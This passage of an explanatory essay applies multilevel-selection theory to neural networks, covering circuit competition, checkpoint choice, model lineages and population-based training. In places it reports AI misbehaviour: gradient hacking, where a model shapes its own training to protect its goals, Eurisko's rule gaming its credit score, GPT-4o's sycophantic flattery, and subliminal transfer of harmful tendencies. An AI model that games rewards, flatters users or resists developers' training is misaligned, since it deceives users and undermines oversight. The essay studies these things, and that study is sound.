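These results support the idea of a race between memorisation and generalisation, but Song and Ye timed the two processes in different networks, using different data. They leave open how the processes interfere when both happen in the same network. They also treat generalisation as the appearance of an ability and don't identify the weights responsible.

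### Rivals that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found competing circuits that also help each other. They trained a two-layer transformer on pictures of handwritten characters. Each example showed two labeled pictures, then a third picture of the same character as one of the first two, and the network had to give the third picture's label.

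Two strategies worked well. In one, in-context learning, the network finds the matching picture and copies the label next to it. In the other, the network has learned in training which label goes with which character, so it finds that label among the two shown and copies it. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that uses in-context learning gives the label now next to the matching picture, while one that uses the pairings it learned in training gives the original label.

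In-context learning dominated early in training, but memory gradually replaced it. Both were present between about 3 million and 20 million examples. By the end, the network almost always gave the original label.

The two strategies used the same second layer, which did the copying. The change happened in the first layer, where the components that had linked each label to the preceding picture started processing each item by itself. To check this, Singh and colleagues combined the final second layer with first layers saved from earlier in training. Each combined network behaved much like the original network had when its first layer was saved. When the researchers kept the first layer fixed at an earlier stage, the network stopped changing strategy.

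The researchers also tested whether the shared layer helped in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. A second layer from a network trained only on the memory task also worked if it was taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million examples into training. Earlier layers were presumably too undeveloped, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

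Singh and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simple loss:

L = (A + 0.1) × B + 0.1 × |a|²|d|²

Here A is the error of in-context learning and B is the error of the memory strategy. The lists of numbers a and d represent the parts unique to each strategy, and A and B also depend on shared parts. Because the formula multiplies the errors, reducing A makes less difference as B gets smaller. Once B reaches zero, the first term no longer supports in-context learning. Because of the added 0.1, reducing B still lowers the loss even when A is zero. The last term penalizes having both a and d at once, and it eventually drives a to zero.

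Without the added 0.1, the faster strategy wins permanently. This suggested that in-context learning would last if the data made it as accurate as memory. Singh and colleagues changed the training examples so that the matching picture was identical to the one in question, rather than another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a larger one with 12 layers.

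This experiment gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these studies, because the researchers swapped the parts and saw the outcome change. It is also the hardest to describe as selection among separate units, because Layer 2 belonged to both strategies. A biologist can count cooperators and defectors because each individual is one or the other. At the level of strategies, one disappeared and another replaced it, but most of the winning circuit's components were already present and had been recombined.

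There is less evidence from ordinary language models. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* examines Llama-3.2-1B, a small commercial model, on tasks such as recalling facts and logical reasoning. It reports evidence that grokking occurs when a model's circuits become more stable across the parts of a task, and that forgetting occurs when they become less stable. This needn't involve competition, since a circuit can become unstable without another circuit replacing it.

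### Could a circuit gain at the model's expense?

In all these experiments, the circuit that gained influence was useful to the network at the time. A selfish gene, by contrast, can spread without helping the animal that carries it. The mouse gene variants described earlier spread partly by disabling sperm that lack them. Biologists call this meiotic drive, after meiosis, the process that makes sperm and eggs. Meiosis normally gives each of a parent's two copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on.

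A driving gene can spread even if it does its carriers a lot of harm. Suppose a male with one copy of an ordinary gene has ten offspring, and five inherit it. If he instead carries one copy of a driving gene that gets into 90% of his sperm but cuts his offspring to eight, about seven inherit it. In the MLS1 equation, the driving gene gains within mice and loses between them, and here the gain is larger.

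The possible AI counterpart to meiotic drive is gradient hacking, in which a model, or part of one, influences how training changes it. The term sometimes refers to a whole model that understands its training and behaves strategically to protect its goals, which would be a conflict between the model and its developers. The comparison with meiotic drive concerns the simpler case of a circuit that persists or spreads, without needing to plan, because of how it affects its own updates.

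The main objection is that gradients reach every weight that affects the loss. A driving gene can succeed independently of the mouse carrying it because it acts on the step that copies genes into sperm. A circuit has no such step to act on, since training updates its weights using the loss of the whole network.

The objection excludes what happened in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko's rules earned a score for the discoveries they made. One rule got a very high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. It could do this because rules could edit the record of credit. Gradient descent calculates credit outside the network, and a circuit can change the result only by changing how the network's outputs depend on its weights.

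Even if the objection is right, training may not remove every useless or harmful circuit. A circuit that is inactive on the training data doesn't affect the loss, so it receives no gradient, and without weight decay it can stay unchanged indefinitely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. But an inactive circuit only survives and doesn't spread the way a driving gene does.

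A circuit may also be hard to remove because other circuits depend on it. The network might do better with a different arrangement, but if every small step towards that arrangement increases the loss, gradient descent will tend to keep the old one. Persisting in this way doesn't make the circuit selfish, because removing it alone would make the network worse.

Reinforcement learning leaves more room for something like drive, because a model's own actions determine much of the experience it learns from. If a circuit steers the model away from certain actions, training can't reinforce them, even if they would have earned more reward. The circuit's weights still receive gradients, but these are computed from a sample of actions that the circuit influenced. This is the closest parallel to a gene that biases which sperm succeed. However, the circuit can't give a sampled action credit for more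 reward than it earned, and developers can reduce the bias by making the model try a wider range of actions.

Whether a circuit gains at the model's expense also depends on how one measures the model's success. When Varma and colleagues' networks ungrokked, the memorising circuit took over and the networks lost almost all their ability to solve new sums. That takeover was harmful if the goal was a network that could add. But the networks had improved by the measure used in training, because with so few training examples left, memorising the answers was more efficient than computing them.

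## Is choosing among checkpoints a selection of whole models?

Gradient descent adjusts the parts of a single network, but developers also choose between networks. They score several candidates, release one and drop the rest. This choice acts on whole models, because a developer who keeps a model keeps all its circuits, good and bad. But MLS2 also requires collectives to reproduce, and a developer can choose a model without making new ones from it.

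### How developers choose

The candidates may be checkpoints from one training run or models from parallel runs that differ in their data, settings or random numbers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers typically end up with several variants that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. The final choice is then a compromise, and a clear lead on a public leaderboard can decide it.

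OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model then behind ChatGPT. Engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one candidate. Automated tests measured the candidate's maths, coding and conversation, and safety tests could block its release. Expert staff also talked to it to look for odd behaviour the tests had missed. Finally, a small number of users tried it, and the company looked at their ratings and preferences.

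*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this testing as a source of selection in addition to training. Developers use evidence that training did not use, such as held-out tests and their own impressions of the model, so a model that earned high reward in training can still fail.

### Survival without reproduction

Suppose a developer trains ten models that score 61, 62 and so on up to 70, then keeps the best and deletes the others. The average score rises from 65.5 to 70. The Price equation can describe this if the surviving model counts as its own offspring, with a fitness of 1, and the deleted models have a fitness of 0. The covariance between fitness and score is 0.45, and dividing it by the average fitness of 0.1 gives the full rise of 4.5 points. The transmission term is zero because the survivor's score doesn't change.

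But the equation also applies to pebbles on a beach, where hard ones outlast soft ones. The ten models vary and differ in success, but the winner has only survived, not reproduced, like the uncopied molecules that Lewontin ruled out, so its fitness under MLS2 is still zero. Even if the copies that a company runs for its users count as offspring, they are identical, so selection cannot act among them. Choosing a checkpoint therefore meets only part of the definition of MLS2, unless the developer then makes new, different models from it.

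Reproduction matters because it lets gains accumulate, whereas choosing once can only find the best model already in the set. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 models should be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. A developer could instead make ten models, produce ten more from the winner, and continue for ten rounds. That also takes 100 models, but the expected gain is about 15 standard deviations if new models inherit the winner's whole advantage and vary as much as the first ten did. Real models would fall short of both assumptions, so the gain would be smaller.

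Two versions of one training method illustrate the difference. RandOpt, the method introduced in Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026), starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. It makes thousands of copies, adds random noise to the weights of each, and tests them on a task. The best copies, often 50 of them, then answer new questions by majority vote. In this version, selection happens only once.

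*Iterative RandOpt* (2026) adds a step in which the base model learns to imitate the winners' answers, then adds noise to the resulting model and repeats the process. After four rounds, the model OLMo-3-7B scored 92.9% on a test of school-level maths problems. A more conventional evolutionary method levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. Ordinary checkpoint choice is like the first version, except that the developer usually keeps one model.

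### How much do models trained alike differ?

Selection among parallel runs requires the runs to produce different models. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

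All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. Another test used sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, a doctor visiting a lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66%. The ordinary test gave a developer almost no way to tell which runs had learned to use word order.

More recent language models can also vary in harmfulness from one training run to the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained groups of five models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Some of that gap came from randomness in the models' answers rather than in their training.

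*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of faithful reasoning, compared two reward schemes using three reinforcement learning runs for each. One scheme had measured effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even their direction depended on the run. The runs differed from each other more than the two schemes did.

Other results suggest much less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the test score was below half a percentage point for models with 32 billion weights, and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to each possible next word. Models with different seeds became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply.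 Only the larger models converged again, and they did so slowly.

These findings are compatible, because models can agree on common tasks and differ on unusual ones. Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement was less reliable for rare words than for frequent ones, and McCoy's runs differed mainly on sentences unlike their training data. Developers may therefore be choosing among models that differ most in behaviour the main tests don't cover.

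### How strong is the choice?

The expected gain from picking the best of n candidates is

gain = ρ × Eₙ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of real quality among the candidates, and ρ is the correlation between real quality and the test score. Eₙ is the number of standard deviations by which the top score should exceed the average. For a bell curve, it is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

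| Candidates | Gain if ρ = 1 | Gain if ρ = 0.93 | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.33 | 1.26 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.01 | 1.62 | 0.84 |

The gains are in standard deviations of real quality. Making a hundred times as many candidates only about doubles the gain, while halving the correlation halves it.

The values 0.93 and 0.26 come from an experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), which trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of real quality was only 0.21. The rest of the variation came from luck in which examples the test contained. If that luck is independent of quality, the correlation between score and quality is 0.21/0.80,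 or 0.26. For the larger model it is 2.08/2.24, or 0.93. The 15% of smaller models with the best scores on one set of examples beat the average by just 0.09 points on another set.

Among the coding models, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten would be about 1.5 points better than average even if the test were perfect, and the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 points better. Few developers could afford 1,000 full training runs of a large model.

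Small corrections during a training run can achieve much more than choosing the best of many candidates. If each gradient step improved a model by a hundredth of a standard deviation, 324 steps would match the expected gain from picking the best of 1,000 candidates. Each step also adjusts each weight individually, whereas picking one model out of 1,000 provides about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. Random errors in individual steps tend to average out, but a single choice depends on luck in one round of testing.

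This comparison assumes that training and testing favour the same things. If developers test for something that training doesn't reward, their choice of checkpoint may be the only selection pressure for it, and even weak pressure could matter.

### Two documented cases

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By the 28th, the company had started to withdraw it.

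The update's automated test results looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

User approval may even have been negatively correlated with the quality the developer cared about, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In that case, ρ in the formula above would be negative, and testing more candidates would make the outcome worse. With a correlation of −0.2, the candidate with the highest approval out of 1,000 would be about 0.65 standard deviations worse than average on that quality.

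OpenAI's early explanation also involved how the parts of the update combined. Each change, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together the changes may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Choosing changes that tested well individually was therefore not enough to produce a good model. The company solved the immediate problem by restoring the previous version. A rejected model can be restored as long as someone has kept its weights, which has no close parallel in biology because extinct species don't return.

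The other case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the site.)

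In a test of how much this might help, two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. If someone picked the higher-scoring copy, biologists would call that drift rather than selection, because the copies don't differ in quality. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies should score about 22 points too high by luck alone.

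Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap may have been real. The size of the usual benefit is uncertain, partly because Singh, Nan and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulations. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use, so the winning variant may not have survived.

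### Networks found by guessing

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues showed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that choosing among whole networks can train one from scratch on very small tasks. Their "guess and check" method sets all the weights at random, tests the network, and repeats until a network gets every training example right. It never calculates a gradient or adjusts part of a network.

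The networks had to tell two kinds of image apart, given 2 to 32 training examples. With more than 10,000 weights, a network could classify every training image correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent.

Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis. Among weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data may take up far more space than those that don't, so a random guess that fits the training data will usually work on new data too. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the design of the networks, because ordinary networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. In its experiments, the result disappeared with a design that lacked this tendency. If the volume hypothesis is right, selecting whole networks and adjusting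 their parts could produce similar networks, and good performance on new data would not show which process was used.

Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the comparison was unfair to gradient descent. The starting weights were so large that training almost stopped once a network got the training images right. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, guessed networks averaged 82.8% on new images and trained ones 83.6%. When Peleg and Hein used standard starting weights, the trained networks rose to 96.3% and the guessed ones stayed about the same. Gradient descent also improved almost every guessed network they used as a starting point. Chiang and colleagues had already noted, in slides for a talk on their work, that gradient descent would do much better if they didn't restrict the comparison to networks with similar losses.

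The gap between gradient descent and guessing may narrow with more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. Guessing would have taken too long, so they used a method from physics to estimate how a typical guessed network would perform. In their basic network, gradient descent beat guessing on handwritten digits by 30.2 points with 30 training images, 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. The gap shrank overall in all six combinations of network and dataset, though in one it grew again between 300 and 600 images. Ordinary networks, whose weights can take many values, may behave differently.

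Even if both methods led to the same networks, they would need vastly different amounts of computation. A series of coin flips has a one in 65,536 chance of matching the labels of 16 images, and about a one in 4.3 billion chance for 32. Guessing networks isn't the same as flipping coins, but the number of guesses needed still rises very quickly with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein's training used 480 gradient steps for 16 images.

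Guessing is much more practical when it starts from a model that is already good. RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on language models with up to 8 billion weights, but achieved almost nothing when it started from an untrained network. RandOpt had an advantage in the comparison because its 50 models voted on each answer, while the reinforcement learning models usually answered once. Some of the improvement was also superficial. On school-level maths problems, one model gained 19.0 points by putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong.

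Gan and Isola also found that the altered models were specialists, and that those that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others. A developer who picks a model for its maths therefore also gets its ability in chemistry, which may have declined.

### When is one circuit responsible?

A model might be selected because of a single circuit. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), McCoy's more successful runs used grammatical structure, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. If one circuit handles word order, a developer who tests for that ability and keeps a successful run is in effect selecting for that circuit.

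A developer who chooses among checkpoints is selecting whole models, even if one circuit is the reason for the choice, because a circuit survives only if its model does. Contextual analysis can miss this. Suppose a circuit adds ten points to the score of any network that contains it. The analysis would find that the rest of the network makes no difference to the circuit's value, so the model's advantage would look like a cross-level byproduct, as with the groups that did better only because they contained more tall organisms. In Krupp's example, where gene variants survived only if their organisms did, contextual analysis likewise missed real selection among organisms.

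The case for treating checkpoint selection as a byproduct of gradient descent is stronger when a single run improves steadily. Suppose a run keeps strengthening a useful circuit, so that the checkpoint at step 10,000 beats the one at step 5,000. A developer who compares the two and keeps the later one ends up with the same model as a developer who stops at step 10,000 without comparing. The difference between the checkpoints comes from changes gradient descent made inside the network. In ten parallel runs of equal length, however, one run may develop the circuit by chance while nine don't. A developer who picked a run at random would have a 90% chance of missing the circuit, so the choice between models matters.

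No source here tests this distinction directly, but researchers could test it by comparing a developer's choice with the last checkpoint, or with a run picked at random. They could also remove the circuit from the winning model to see whether its lead disappears, then add it to a losing model to see whether that model catches up. Researchers did something similar when they combined layers from different checkpoints of the small transformer that switched from in-context learning to memory.

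A transplant might fail with McCoy's models. The 2023 study cites earlier work finding that the two kinds of run lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The circuit for word order may therefore depend on many other weights that differ between the runs. If it helps only alongside those weights, the advantage belongs to the model as a whole.

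## Do models reproduce in the way multilevel selection 2 requires?

Developers often build new models from old ones, so a model can have successors as well as survive. Selection among models counts as MLS2 only if the models meet Lewontin's three conditions, one of which is that successors resemble the models they were built from. The breeder's equation shows why this resemblance matters.

### Reproduction without resemblance

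The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus that of the whole population. The response, R, is the offspring's average minus the population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that the offspring keep on average.

Suppose a group of models averages 60 points on a test, and a developer makes successors only from a subset that averages 70. The selection differential is the difference between the two averages, 10 points. The table shows what happens if it stays at 10 in every generation.

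| Heritability | Average after one generation | Average after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 100 |

If heritability (h²) is zero, no amount of selection by the developer will raise the average. In the Price equation, S is the selection term divided by average fitness, and the transmission term includes the offspring's return towards the average. Selection adds 10 points in both cases, but transmission takes away 6 of them when h² is 0.4 and all 10 when h² is zero.

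Retraining a model from scratch can reproduce it without passing on its advantage. McCoy's 100 BERT models, described earlier, were all trained with the same recipe but differed widely in how well they used word order. If a developer took the best model's recipe and trained again with a new random seed, the new model should be expected to do no better than the average of the 100. Copying the best model's weights would preserve its advantage.

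Scores can also rise from one generation to the next without selection. If better data adds 15 points to every successor, the average in the middle row of the table rises by 19 points in one generation, and only 4 of those points come from selection. Steady progress across a model lineage is therefore weak evidence that selection among models caused it.

### What passes from one model to the next

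| How developers make the new model | What it receives | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | All of the old model's weights | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower task) | The old model's weights as a starting point | Whatever the new training overwrites |
| Merging | A combination of several models' weights | Circuits that depend on one parent's exact arrangement |
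| Distillation | The old model's answers, often with the probability of each alternative | The internal arrangement behind the answers |
| Training on a predecessor's text | A sample of its writing, usually mixed with other sources | Most of what the sample doesn't show |

Copying a model gives perfect resemblance but no new variation. Fine-tuning adds variation while keeping heritability high for most traits, because a short period of further training leaves much of the network unchanged.

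Merging usually means averaging the corresponding weights of two or more models. The small network described earlier, which multiplies its input by a and then by b and should give 1, shows how this can fail. A network with a = 2 and b = 0.5 gives the right output, and so does one with a = 0.5 and b = 2. Their average has 1.25 for both weights and gives 1.56, because the two parents reach the right output with very different weights. If the parents instead have weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and of 0.9 and 1.1, each gives 0.99, and their average gives exactly 1. Merging is safer between closely related models, such as two fine-tuned from the same base.

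Averaging also reduces variation. If models pair at random and every pair leaves offspring with averaged weights, the variance of each weight halves each generation. Critics of Darwin raised the same problem when biologists still thought offspring blended their parents' traits.

Distillation and training on a predecessor's text pass on behaviour without copying weights, and the new model can inherit traits that its training data doesn't show. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made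 prone to harmful answers. A model trained on these numbers picked up the same tendency, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof, simplified here. Suppose the teacher and student started from the same weights, and the teacher's then changed by a small amount Δ. For any input, let g be the list of slopes that show how much each weight affects the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ, the sum of each weight's change times its slope. Training the student to close this gap moves its weights in proportion to (g·Δ)g. The movement along Δ is proportional to (g·Δ)², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student's weights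 towards the teacher's or sideways, never away from them. If the two started from different weights, making their outputs more alike needn't make their weights more alike.

Models can therefore inherit traits through data alone, at least from related models, and a developer who distils a model to copy its mathematical ability may also pass on a tendency that nobody tested for. A model trained on text from another company's unrelated model should inherit much less, mostly what the text openly contains. It may also learn from the text of dozens of models, which makes it hard to say which one is its parent.

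### Family trees among public models

Models published for others to adapt have formed some very large families. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and linked fine-tuned models to the models they came from. The family trees varied widely in size and shape. Models in the same family were more alike than unrelated models in traits such as language and licence, which the researchers took from the models' descriptions and other published information.

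But siblings tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the reverse. If each child differed from its parent in a random 5 of 100 traits, two siblings would differ in about 10. The siblings on Hugging Face were more alike than this because people adapting the same parent made similar changes. They tended to make multilingual models English-only, for example, and to replace restrictive licences with permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's licence.

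Changes in the same direction affect heritability only if they erase the differences between models. If every child supports three fewer languages than its parent, parents that support many languages still have children that support more than most. But if every child supports only English, the number of languages is no longer heritable.

These families come close to MLS2. The models differ, some have far more descendants than others, and relatives resemble each other. But the family trees don't establish that inherited traits cause the differences in number of descendants. People may adapt a model because a famous company released it, and its descendants don't inherit the publicity. Size is a better candidate for such a trait, since a fine-tuned model is usually as big as its parent. If people prefer to adapt small models because they run on cheap hardware, and adapt the small models' descendants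 for the same reason, small models will make up a growing share of the population through MLS2. Until someone shows that a trait works this way, public model families are only partly a case of MLS2. The researchers also measured what people wrote about the models, which may differ from how the models behave.

### Population-based training

Some training methods breed networks on purpose. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced one at DeepMind in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It works roughly as follows:

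1. Start several networks with different random weights and different settings, such as the learning rate.
2. Train each network separately for a while.
3. Test them all, and replace the weights and settings of a poor network with those of a good one.
4. Change the copied settings a little at random, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. Return to the second step.

Suppose four networks score 50, 60, 70 and 80. The program replaces the worst with a copy of the best, which raises the average from 65 to 72.5. Further training then raises each score by 5 points, which brings the average to 77.5. If a network that stays in the population counts as its own offspring, the best network has two offspring, the worst has none, and the other two have one each. The MLS2 equation then gives a selection term of 7.5 and a transmission term of 5.

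This is MLS2 because whole networks leave different numbers of daughter networks, the daughters inherit the weights and settings that made their parents successful, and the gains accumulate over many rounds. The program does the copying, but MLS2 is defined by the number of new collectives, regardless of what makes them.

The MLS1 and MLS2 counts agree here because every copy of a network contains one copy of each of its circuits, so no circuit can leave more copies than the others in that network. Gardner and Grafen call this repression of competition. Bourrat argues that the two counts agree in the long run when collectives have a fixed size, and here they agree exactly, even in the short run.

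### Learning that offspring inherit, and learning they don't

In population-based training, a copied network starts with everything its parent has learned. Frank calls this heritable learning and contrasts it with methods that discard what each network learns and pass on only its starting point. Most animals reproduce in the second way, so a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength their parent gained from the work.

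Suppose network A scores 40 before training and 70 afterwards, while network B goes from 55 to 65. A program that selects on the final score will choose A. If it copies A's trained weights, the daughter starts at 70, and the program is selecting for skill. If it copies A's original weights, the daughter starts at 40 and has to learn everything again, but it inherits whatever made A a fast learner, so the program is selecting for the ability to learn.

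Learning can guide selection even when what is learned is discarded, as a model by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed. In Frank's simplified version, each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one of about a million possible strings is useful. Without learning, selection can't favour strings that are closer to the right one, because a string with 19 correct digits does no better than one with none. Learning gives each individual several rounds of random changes in which to find the right string, but the individual passes on only the string it inherited. Suppose each round starts from the inherited string and each digit has a one in ten chance of changing. A string with one wrong digit then has a 1.4% chance of becoming correct in a round, and a string with two wrong digits has a 0.15% chance. Strings closer to the right one therefore have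 more offspring, so the population can move towards it step by step.

Frank describes a similar method for neural networks. Each network inherits its starting weights and its learning rate, trains by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, and then reproduces according to its final performance. The next generation receives only the inherited values. This is also MLS2, but the heritable trait is a way of learning. Another method, model-agnostic meta-learning, has the same two loops but adjusts a single set of starting weights by gradient descent, so it has no population of networks and is not MLS2.

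When developers fine-tune an existing model, the new model inherits what the original learned. But later models don't inherit what a chatbot picks up during a conversation unless a developer trains them on a record of it, much as a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he develops through work.

### Evolution strategies

Despite their name, evolution strategies are further from MLS2 than population-based training is. The program makes many copies of one network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores them all. It then discards the copies, so none of them reproduces, and moves the original network's weights towards the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones.

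Suppose the original network has a weight of 0.50. One copy has 0.02 added to this weight and scores 80, and another has 0.02 subtracted and scores 60. The program rescales the scores so that their average is zero, which turns them into +1 and −1. It then multiplies each score by the noise, which is the change made to that copy's weight. The result is 0.02 both times, because the losing copy's score and noise are both negative. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.01 to 0.51. The losing copy influenced this result as much as the winner did, because its low score pushed the weight away from its own value. An organism can't influence the next generation this way, because it can't leave fewer than zero offspring.

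With small noise and many copies, the average step follows the slope of the score, much like the random changes that Whitelam and colleagues studied. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using only 30 copies per round, although engineers had long assumed that the method would need impossibly many copies to train such large networks. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the method beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

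Evolution strategies are partly MLS2. The variants are whole networks, the program scores each one as a whole, and each gain carries over to the next round. But no copy founds its own lineage. Each new network blends the original with all its altered copies, so there is only one lineage and no competition between lineages.

### Algorithms with two levels of fitness

The multilevel genetic algorithm MLSGA uses the labels MLS1 and MLS2. *cMLSGA* (Grudniewski and Sobey, 2021) describes and extends it. The particles are candidate solutions to a problem with more than one objective, such as designing a ship that is both cheap and fast. A sorting program first divides a random population into collectives of similar solutions. The extended version has 1,000 solutions in eight collectives. The solutions in each collective then breed among themselves. After a set number of generations, the algorithm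 deletes the collective with the lowest fitness and replaces it with copies of the best solutions from the other seven.

The algorithm can use different definitions of fitness for different collectives. Under the MLS1 definition, it scores a collective on all the objectives combined. Under the definition that Grudniewski and Sobey call MLS2, it scores individual solutions on one objective and the collective on another. For example, it might select a collective for the speed of its ships and select the ships within it on price. A third definition swaps the two objectives. These differences lead the collectives to search different regions, which produces a wider range of designs. On 60 two-objective test problems, the extended algorithm had an average rank of about 3.2 among nine algorithms on one standard measure, and the runner-up had about 3.9.

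The algorithm is at most partly MLS2 in the biologists' sense. It does select between collectives, because it regularly eliminates the worst one and refills it. But it never counts how many new collectives a collective founds, and a refilled collective has no single parent, since its members may come from all seven survivors. In the extended version, half the collectives use one breeding method and half use another, and a refilled collective takes its method from the collective that died. So even if one method is better, the collectives that use it can't pass it on to new collectives. The algorithm is closer to MLS1 with occasional extinctions, because it is the solutions that reproduce.

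### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these methods, a person or program controls what is copied and when. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contrasts such centrally run algorithms with programs that copy themselves. A central algorithm makes the whole population reproduce at the same time and keeps its size constant. Self-copying programs survive as long as they meet certain conditions, and those that survive longer tend to leave more copies. Their populations grow, shrink and sometimes go extinct. Researchers at Bell Labs built the first digital world of this kind, called Darwin, in 1961.

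In the abstract of *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios for future AI, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They write that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

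Their examples include Tierra, a digital world in which short programs compete for memory and processing time. Some programs became parasites that left out the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so the parasites multiplied quickly as long as there were hosts to exploit. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Nobody had set parasitism as a goal. A breeder who scored the programs on a useful task could have removed the parasites, but in Tierra a program's success depended only on how many copies it made.

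The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, is harder to classify. Its population consists of coding agents, programs that use a language model to do software tasks. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests the new version, and adds it to the archive if it works. Better agents are more likely to become parents, and offspring inherit most of their parent's code, so by the definitions used here this is MLS2 among agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario, partly because the agents improve the skill that produces new agents. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that none of the agents copies itself outside the experiment.

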